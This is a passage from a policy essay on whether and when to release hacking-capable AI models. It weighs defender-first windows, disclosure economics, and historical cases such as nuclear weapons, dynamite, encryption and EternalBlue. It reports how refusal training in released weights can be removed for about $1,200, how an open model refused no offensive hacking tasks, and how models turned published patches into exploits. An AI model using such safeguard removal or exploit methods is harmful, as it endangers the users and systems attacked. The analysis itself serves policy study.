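|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 months | 42% | 10% | 8% |
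| 1 year | 70% | 26% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 34% | 11% |

Extending the window beyond a year barely helps the fast defenders, because most adversaries who will beat them have done so by then. Paying for quicker repairs would help more. Coverage also matters, since the selected defenders in Commey's baseline have about half the reach of defenders under open release.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same race for individual software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or study a shipped patch to see what it fixed. The estimated weekly chances of completing each step imply the following average times for a single flaw, excluding attacks that start from a shipped patch.

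| Defender uses | Attacker uses | Patch shipped after | Exploit ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model lengthens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to about three, while giving it only to the defender lets the patch ship first. In the full model, the best defender-first window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also randomly varied their estimates for four successive model upgrades, and some defender-first window was best in 80% to 95% of the variations.

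They conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers, not from both sides becoming more capable. No attacker in their model can cause a catastrophe, because each exploit does limited damage, and a six-month lead wouldn't keep real attackers below the catastrophe threshold after it ended. The estimates are also uncertain, because they come from GPT-5.1 playing five expert personas who read benchmark results and other published evidence. With the estimates for the older GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch in 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39 to write an exploit. The attacker's lead therefore depends on newer models having become much better at writing exploits, not just on the defender's extra steps.

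Software companies have long used windows of this kind. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes it after a deadline, typically 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses a coordinator who sets the deadline and a vendor who decides how quickly to write a patch. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists, and permanent secrecy removes the pressure on the vendor to write one, so a deadline in between is best.

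Later work shows that the benefit is fragile. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal point out in *Network Security* that an update protects only the people who install it, while its disclosure helps hackers work out the flaw. Canann (2019) finds in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can easily search for new flaws, since they will then attack whether or not the vendor discloses anything. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing flaws. But it also shortens the safe period after disclosure. Landolt and colleagues report that turning a patch into an exploit now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

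A 90-day disclosure window for a software flaw and a period of early access to an AI model leave defenders in different positions when they end. After 90 days, the vendor has usually patched the reported flaw. Once the model is released more widely, defenders have fixed only the flaws they have found so far, and attackers can use the model to look for others. The deadline also puts no pressure on a hospital that never received the model and doesn't know the deadline exists.

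### What the simulation can and can't show

Commey combines all these effects in a computer model, in which harm grows at an increasing rate as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. To test how much the assumptions matter, Commey varied thirteen inputs over narrow, medium and wide ranges, with 2,048 combinations for each range. The table gives each policy's baseline score, where higher is better, and how often that policy scored best.

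| Policy | Baseline score | Best, medium ranges | Best, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each policy is best for some values, even within the narrow ranges. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, because Commey chose the ranges and did not estimate them from data. The best window at the baseline, 1.72 years, is not a recommendation either, because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

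The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. With the medium ranges, controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter and 38.2% when it is in its highest. That share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, increase. It falls less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, and knowing that speed alone isn't enough to choose a policy.

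Nobody has measured most of these inputs. Commey's list of missing evidence includes how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes, how many attackers would gain the capability only through a public release, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. A model's availability is a poor guide to how quickly defenders can find a substitute. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so a hospital that downloads the weights may still be unable to use them.

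The model also assumes that groups find substitutes independently. A rival's open release breaks this assumption because it gives everyone a substitute at once. Defenders then no longer wait longer than adversaries, which removes much of the imbalance that makes withholding backfire.

Catastrophe has little influence on the baseline result. Most of the harm in the model depends on the gap between adversaries and defenders, so a disaster that one holder could cause has to be counted in the irreversibility cost. Commey sets this cost at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, less than the 0.62 assigned to one year of opportunistic misuse without safeguards. The cost is subtracted from the score, so raising it enough changes the ranking. Control overtakes immediate safeguarded release when the cost reaches about 0.73, and the 1.72-year window when it reaches about 1.1. If a catastrophe added 1,000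 to the cost, an extra 0.035 percentage points of risk would make control better than immediate release, and an extra 0.07 points would make it better than the window.

But controlled access can also cause irreversible losses, for example if a government captures the provider. The baseline sets these losses at zero. If lasting domination also counted as a loss of 1,000 units, similarly tiny probabilities of it would make release the better choice again. For anyone who takes both disasters seriously, the choice again depends on the earlier inequality between the two risks, and the speed of substitution matters mainly because it affects those risks.

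### Time to adapt

Some opponents of diffusion want to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious people indefinitely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it irresponsible to publish models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. The policy researcher Helen Toner replied to them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

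Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Export controls on chips can limit who trains the leading models, because those always need enormous computing clusters. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and often goes from needing a world-class cluster to needing only a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. The catastrophe threshold is a fixed capability, so controls against it have the same problem.

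Toner doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. She calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability an *adaptation buffer*. She wants governments to use it to train infrastructure operators, stockpile protective equipment and develop broad-spectrum antivirals. Many of these measures don't require access to the withheld model, so the buffer can help people who would never be selected as defenders.

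Short delays to open releases would lengthen the buffer, and so would better forecasts. Suppose a protective measure takes two years on average to put in place, under the same constant-rate assumption as before. If open models are six months behind the frontier, the chance of finishing before they catch up is 22%. A reliable warning one year before the frontier model appears would raise that chance to 53%, without withholding anything for longer.

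Pilz and colleagues call the same interval a "critical period" and want leading developers to tell governments about dangerous capabilities when it begins. These developers could also use their stronger models and larger stock of chips for defence, though even a stronger model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Her argument also leaves out the danger of AI systems taking over, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

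### Keeping the option open

A developer can't recall published weights or make sure that every copy receives safety updates, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. Postponing publication therefore has *option value*, because the developer can still decide whether to publish when more is known.

Delaying a model's publication is valuable only if someone uses the time to learn or to prepare. Suppose that publishing is worth 10 if the model is harmless and −60 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing today has an expected value of 9 − 6 = 3, so it looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay reduced the benefit of a harmless model from 10 to 8, waiting would be worth 7.2, because the developer would publish only a harmless model. If nobody learned anything during the year and the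 developer published anyway, waiting would be worth only 1.2.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, because some dangers appear only when many people use a technology. They consider a regulator who knows less than the company and is unsure what the company wants. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A hosted model suits such a limit, unlike published weights, because the provider can admit customers gradually and learn from what they do. The proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, which many supporters of diffusion doubt.

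Option value can also count against waiting. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) explains that in environmental economics, the unrecoverable cost of a new regulation is a reason to wait for more evidence, while lasting damage to nature is a reason to act early. Withholding an AI model could also do lasting damage by entrenching the company that has it, since publishing the model later wouldn't free customers who already depend on the company's products. Pilz and colleagues describe how an early leader can build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, and stay dominant even after rivals have caught up technically.

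Developers don't bear all the consequences of their choice. A company that restricts access to a hosted model keeps its subscriptions and usage data whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so Commey expects it to restrict more than society would want in some cases. A company that wants to undercut a competitor may publish too readily, because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

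In the numerical example, waiting a year gains 4.2. If lasting domination were as bad as publishing a dangerous model, the gain would disappear once the delay raised the chance of domination by seven percentage points. A single year probably adds less than that. But the company can make the same argument again each year, and a series of reasonable delays can add up to permanent control.

A fixed release date would prevent this, but the company would then have to release the model even if it had turned out to be dangerous in the meantime. Commey would instead tie a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. That is safer as long as someone other than the company decides whether defenders have reached the milestones.

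## What happened when other powerful technologies spread

Powerful technologies have spread before, sometimes because governments gave up on controlling them and sometimes despite strenuous controls. The cases below differ mainly in who ended up with the technology.

| Technology | Who obtained it | How fast it spread | Attempts at control | Main harm | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states today | One state every nine years on average | Treaties, inspections, export limits, air strikes | Two cities destroyed in 1945, then near-accidents | Deterrence |
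| Dynamite | Industry, then bombers | Factories in over a dozen countries within ten years | Licences for makers and buyers | Assassinations and hundreds of bombings | Regulation and policing |
| Kalashnikov rifle | Armies, then rebels and criminals | Several decades | Weak export rules | Deadlier civil wars | Armour, disarmament after wars |
| Strong encryption | Anyone with a computer | Days for the software, two decades for general use | American export limits, mostly dropped in 2000 | Hidden crimes, ransomware | Police hacking, informants, other records |
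| EternalBlue, a hacking tool | One spy agency, then everyone | Overnight | Secrecy | Billions of dollars in damage | A software update |

### Nuclear weapons and the forecasts that failed

At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he feared that, unless talks to ban nuclear tests succeeded, the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Governments agreed on a partial test ban that summer, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Some governments also used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

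Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, cites an estimate that more than forty countries could already have built a bomb, at a time when seven had. Treaties and air strikes explain only part of this gap. Many of the countries that held back felt safe without a bomb or relied on an ally. South Korean officials, for instance, thought the loss of American support would outweigh the benefits of a bomb. This kind of restraint is much less likely with AI, because a capable model is useful to almost anyone who can run it, whereas a bomb is expensive, makes its owner a target and has no everyday use.

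Scarce materials have been a much greater obstacle for small actors than for states. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and in 1993 it bought a sheep station in Australia, partly to look for uranium. It never came close to making a nuclear bomb. Inspectors can also watch the few plants that can enrich uranium, so control doesn't depend on keeping physics secret. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI lacks this obstacle once a developer releases a model's weights. Training a leading model requires scarce chips, but anyone can copy the released weights.

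### The Waltz and Sagan debate

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, thought that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer. Scott Sagan, who studies how organisations fail, disagreed with him in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003).

Waltz mainly argues that nuclear weapons deter attackers because they can't be sure of escaping retaliation. A government may gamble on a conventional war it will probably win, because even defeat brings limited losses. Against a nuclear state, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, because it could lose several cities. Its rulers don't need to be especially rational, as long as they want to keep a country to rule. Waltz gives the example of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, who quickly stopped provoking Britain when it seemed that British troops might come.

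Sagan accepts that governments ought to behave this way. But armed forces look after the weapons, and they have their own routines and interests. The two men therefore disagree about three conditions that deterrence must meet.

Stable nuclear deterrence requires that no state attack a rival that is still building its first weapons. Waltz thinks such a preventive war has little appeal, because a country bombed early can start again and one bombed later may already have a weapon to fire back. Sagan found that senior American officers nevertheless wanted one against the Soviet Union. In August 1953, General Nathan Twining of the Air Force warned that the United States would soon be entrusting its survival to "a small group of proven barbarians", and urged it to prepare for decisions that might mean general war. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both refused. Eisenhower asked a group of officers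 what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan worries that some new nuclear states have no civilian leader strong enough to refuse officers who want a preventive war.

Each side's weapons must also be able to survive a first strike. Waltz considers this easy, because warheads are small and a state could hide ten real ones among ten dummies. In 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but wouldn't guarantee destroying the rest. Sagan replies that armies are bad at hiding things. In the 1970s, the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about submarine patrols through an undersea cable, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The American navy found and tapped the cable. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s. This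 supports Sagan, because China's weapons were vulnerable for much longer than Waltz's theory suggests, and the Soviet Union prepared an attack in 1969. But the Soviet Union never carried out the attack, which supports Waltz.

Finally, nobody must fire a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expects every nuclear state to take good care of its weapons, because an accident could bring retaliation. Sagan describes what happened during the Cuban missile crisis in a country with every reason to be careful:

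- The US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles in California, then launched the tenth on a routine test that Soviet observers could have mistaken for an attack.
- Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence.
- Air defence headquarters received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape.

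Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more accidents because they have less money for safety devices and their secrecy prevents outsiders from checking their work. UN inspectors said that the bomb Iraq was designing before 1991 might have gone off if a rifle bullet had hit it. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack may let subordinates fire on their own judgement, as Saddam Hussein let senior commanders do with chemical and biological weapons during the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, American bombs caused such a large explosion at an ammunition store that Israel and the Soviet Union asked Washington about it. An Iraqi commander could have taken it for a nuclear attack. Political turmoil adds to the danger. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal test-fired a missile 800 kilometres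 across the country with a live nuclear warhead on board.

### Near-accidents and what they say about the few

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when a state came close to using nuclear weapons. The causes included a faulty computer chip, a military exercise that looked like preparation for war, and a research rocket that Russia mistook for a missile. Several times an individual prevented disaster by disobeying the rules. Experts disagree about which incidents were close calls, as Chatham House (2022) acknowledges, so the list is better evidence of how such incidents happen than of how often they do.

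Ten of the thirteen involved the first three nuclear powers: the United States, Britain, and the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia. That counts against the view that a few powerful holders are safe because someone supervises them. But it doesn't show that newer nuclear states are safer, because the first three have had far more weapons for longer, and historians can read more of their archives.

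The newer states account for the other three. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, as Sagan recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, and fought a war around Kargil a year later. Waltz had predicted that nuclear states would keep their wars small, and they did in this case. But the new weapons didn't prevent the war, and Lewis and colleagues count it as a near use.

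Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Waltz's debate with Sagan unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is true if a single nuclear explosion would prove Waltz wrong. But Waltz accepted that small states might one day use their weapons, and wrote that the world would not end if they did. If minor powers exchanged a few bombs, the result would be horrifying but probably below the catastrophe threshold, so one such war wouldn't refute his claim that gradual spread does more good than harm.

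Neither Waltz's nor Cimbala's argument offers much support for giving AI to many small actors. Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly enough for each new owner to learn to live with them, and he explicitly rejected rapid spread. He also credited much of the peace since 1945 to a world with only two great powers, each able to watch the other. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) warns that several regional nuclear rivalries may be harder to manage than the rivalry between those two powers.

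A further difficulty is that a small arsenal helps a weak state resist domination because of the damage it can do, even if a rival has far more weapons. In 1979, China had perhaps 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and some obsolete bombers, far fewer weapons than the Soviet Union. Waltz argued that this was enough, because the loss of even a few cities would outweigh anything Moscow could gain. He quoted an earlier scholar's remark that with such weapons, "arguments based on relative advantage lose their point". Open-weight users who stay below the catastrophe threshold cannot make a comparable threat, so if AI helps them resist a dominant power, it has to do so in some other way.

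### Dynamite and the assault rifle

Individuals and small groups gained access to dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and in 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed at least 30 people. In *Power to the People* (2020), a history of terrorists' weapons, Audrey Kurth Cronin asks why some inventions spread violence in this way and others don't.

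Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes between open and closed technologies. It describes nuclear weapons and radar as closed, because they needed a great deal of capital and governments kept the details secret. It describes dynamite as open, because hobbyists and businesses could buy it and find new uses for it. She compares today's digital technologies to dynamite. Individuals can now recruit people for violence, strike at a distance, and coordinate complex systems, all of which once took a national army.

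Openness alone isn't enough, because most things people can buy make poor weapons. According to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of the book, small groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide, effective, and useful in many settings. It also helps if a weapon has symbolic force, works well with other new technologies, and can be used in unexpected ways. Dynamite became famous as an assassin's weapon, and new mass newspapers carried reports of the explosions around the world. Each success attracted recruits, who carried out more bombings and improved the methods.

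Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This suggests that access to explosives mattered as well as anger. But manufacturers built factories near mines and industrial cities, where bombers would also have found targets and recruits, so the pattern isn't conclusive. The effect of regulation is better evidence. European governments restricted explosives, and bombings declined there. The United States did much less, and anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Hammes writes that the bombings stopped only when the country dealt with the social causes.

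This success may be hard to repeat with AI. A bomber uses up dynamite and has to buy more, so a licensing law can still restrict supply long after the recipe becomes public. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without going back to the supplier.

The Kalashnikov rifle is more like a downloaded model in this respect, because it can last for decades. The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 in 1949, and factories in Eastern Europe, Egypt and China later made large numbers that reached rebels through legal and illegal markets. The rifle gave a small unit at least as much firepower as government soldiers in a close fight. Cronin's publisher says dynamite and the AK-47 spurred movements that killed millions, but no one can say how many people would have died in the same wars with other guns.

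The rifle also shows the benefit that supporters of diffusion expect. Guerrillas with cheap rifles made it too hard for colonial powers to stay, even though those powers had aircraft and artillery. But many of the governments that replaced the colonial powers used the same rifles to rule by force, so arming the weak did not guarantee that they would be free from domination later.

Cronin finds that insurgents have rarely used the newest technology, and instead take something already common and use it in an unexpected way. Islamic State did this in 2017 with shop-bought and homemade drones, flying 70 missions in one day and bringing Iraqi troops almost to a standstill. If this pattern holds for AI, keeping small actors six months or a year behind the best models will do little to stop them, because they would have chosen an older model anyway.

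### Encryption and the end of export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Companies could usually sell products abroad only if they used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995, a French student found such a key in eight days by trying combinations on about 120 computers.

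US export controls on encryption were failing in the 1990s. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while government agencies kept spare keys. A researcher found a way to use the chip without leaving a usable key, and few people bought it. In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government lifted most export limits in 2000.

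Encryption now protects bank transfers, private messages and most web traffic. But the export controls did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weak export-grade keys, which software still supported fifteen years after the rules changed.

The effect on crime was smaller than the government had feared, at least at first. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, warned in the 1990s that drug lords and terrorists would be able to communicate without fear of interception. American courts authorised 3,576 wiretaps in 2013. State investigators encountered encryption in 41 of them, and in nine they couldn't read the messages. These figures understate the problem, because police don't request wiretaps they know will be useless. Phone makers and messaging services also began encrypting far more by default over the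 next few years. But police found other methods. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 this had led to more than 6,500 arrests.

Other harms have been harder to contain. When messages are encrypted from sender to recipient, a provider can't scan them for images of child abuse. Strong encryption also made modern ransomware possible by letting criminals lock a victim's files with a key that only they hold. The researchers Adam Young and Moti Yung described this kind of extortion in 1996, during the debate over encryption exports, but few people in that debate had considered it.

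Supporters of open weights often cite this history, and it does justify scepticism when officials predict disaster. Encryption also moved power from governments to individuals without giving anyone the means of mass murder, as the strategy needs AI to do. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and even perfect encryption is far below the catastrophe threshold. Its safe release is therefore poor evidence that it would be safe to release a model that can find software flaws or help someone make a weapon.

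### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was the kind of holder that opponents of diffusion prefer, a single organisation with tight security that answered to courts and Congress. It discovered a flaw in how Windows computers share files and wrote a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used the tool for spying for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. It told Microsoft after learning that someone might have stolen the tool. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online for anyone to download.

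On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used it to spread by itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached over 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The government put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run as high as $4 billion, though victims paid only about $140,000 in ransoms. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the first wave within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

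NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom didn't recover any data. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. Maersk could restore its network only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, leaving one intact copy of a vital database.

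Microsoft had offered the fix 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Most of WannaCry's victims used Windows 7, for which the fix was free. NotPetya could still spread to updated machines, because it also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in. As in Lohn's model of layered defences, one stolen administrator password could defeat several layers at once.

American and British officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so the worst attacks with a tool that anyone could download came from states. Criminals mostly used it for profit. In 2018, the security company Proofpoint described one gang that had taken over more than half a million Windows computers to generate cryptocurrency, earning perhaps $3 million. Supporters of diffusion could find this somewhat reassuring, because wide availability didn't lead thousands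 of small groups to cause damage on NotPetya's scale. But a capability leaked from a controlled organisation can strengthen other powerful states.

The EternalBlue case is also evidence against secrecy. While the NSA kept the flaw to itself, every Windows user was exposed to anyone else who found it. AI companies that keep a dangerous model private face the same risk of theft, though a model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out than a small program. Theft of a model would also do more lasting damage, because no single update could make the stolen model harmless, whereas Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue used.

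### Having a technology and being able to use it

Thousands of people could download EternalBlue, but few did much with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such gaps between access and use in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his *adoption capacity* theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and a lot of change. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but only a few navies have ever operated them well, because running an airfield at sea takes a lot of money and years of practice. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation, so a rich state can adopt them without rebuilding its army.

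Of Horowitz's cases, suicide bombing is the most relevant to small actors. It costs little, but a group has to recruit and prepare people who will die, and justify this to its supporters. Established groups with methods that already worked, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain, didn't adopt it. Younger groups with links to earlier users often did. The need to reorganise is therefore less of an obstacle for new groups, which have no established methods to change.

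In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, when its use spreads across many industries. This takes decades and depends on having enough ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and much of science, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread new machinery more widely. Ding's theory suggests that publishing an AI model does less to equalise power than one might expect, because the countries and companies with the most skilled people will get the most out of it.

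AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken this obstacle by supplying some of the missing skill. The effect is greatest where skill is the main thing people lack. Turning a software flaw into a working attack takes expertise and a computer, and Mythos Preview could already do the expert's part in spring 2026. An agent can't produce enriched uranium, though it could help someone who already had some.

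Agents could also replace accomplices. Suppose a plot needs ten helpers, each with a one-in-ten chance of going to the police. The chance that nobody reports it is 35%. If software replaces eight of the helpers, that chance rises to 81%. Helpers can also refuse at the last moment, as did some of the people Lewis and colleagues credit with preventing nuclear war. The provider of a hosted agent might notice the plot and alert the police, but no provider monitors a downloaded agent.

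Defenders will probably benefit more slowly than attackers. AI can help a hospital with chores such as testing updates and scheduling downtime, which delayed patching and left many computers exposed to WannaCry after the fix was available. But the hospital still has to reorganise its work around the new tools. In Horowitz's terms, agents reduce the organisational demands on a lone attacker more than on a large defender. The old delays may largely remain for the kind of diffusion Ding describes, across a whole economy.

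### The limits of the record

The nuclear record is too short to measure a small yearly risk. States have gone 81 years without using a nuclear weapon in war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been only 8%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, but does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. In the earlier example, whether diffusion was worthwhile depended on a difference of 0.3% a year, which is too small to detect in a record of this length.

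Survivorship bias further weakens the historical evidence about the largest disasters, since nobody would be left to record a war that killed everyone. Near-accidents are more useful evidence because they leave witnesses, even if the witnesses disagree about how close they came to disaster.

Five cases are also too few to isolate causes. Dynamite and nuclear weapons differ in cost, materials, destructive power and who wanted them, so comparing them can't show which difference kept nuclear weapons out of the hands of small groups. Writers also tend to pick technologies famous for the harm they did or for failed attempts to control them, and to overlook dangerous ones that stayed in a few laboratories.

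No case combines many small holders with the means to end civilisation, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence. Bombers, rebels and hackers all had tools whose worst effects people could recover from. The nuclear powers have weapons that might exceed the catastrophe threshold, but they are states with territory and populations to lose. A good record in both groups does not rule out disaster if small actors gain much greater destructive power.

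A historian of explosives in 1944 would have had centuries of evidence to study. One of the worst accidents on record was the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada, which killed nearly 2,000 people. In August 1945, a single bomb killed tens of thousands in Hiroshima.

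## The spread of AI hacking ability in 2026

EternalBlue was a tool for exploiting one flaw, but in 2026 the ability to make such tools spread from a few closed models to anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3. Because it spread in stages, the year serves as a rough natural experiment. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai had promised the weights of GLM-5.3 for 28 August, the date KIberblick gives for their release, but published them on the 25th, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*. The defenders in Glasswing therefore had a 20-week head start, slightly shorter than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues had estimated to be best.

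The experiment has no control group, because we can't observe what would have happened if Z.ai had kept its weights private. Other models were also becoming more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon joined Mythos Preview as the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI could still cut off its customers, but open models were improving too, with GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. Any change in crime after August could be partly due to these models.

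### Two ways of choosing defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. That is a fair complaint, since Anthropic picked the members of the Mythos programme.

For eleven days, Z.ai restricted access to its model much as Anthropic did, with tiered access for security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai then published the weights, after which most of these protections no longer constrained anyone with a private copy.

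A model keeps its training to refuse when its weights are released, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AISI. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

Tests of how well an open model resists requests worded to trick it are therefore of limited use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledged this when it found that GLM-5.2 may resist such tricks better than other Chinese open models. Few attackers would have needed tricks, since the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

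*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills near the frontier. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had signed the open letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible if one supports open models only below some level of danger, but the letter set no such level.

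### What the head start achieved

Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities counts the flaws that defenders found, fixed or not. It doesn't show how many they missed, but one of Anthropic's tests suggests there were many. According to Vonk, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

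Defenders probably search popular browsers first. If a comparable model could still find new bugs in one after months of Glasswing, that browser's defenders hadn't reached what Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation, where they have already fixed most of what an attacker finds. One demonstration isn't enough to tell how typical this is. Anthropic reported the bugs, so a defender also benefited from GLM-5.3 in this case.

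Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its open code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim.

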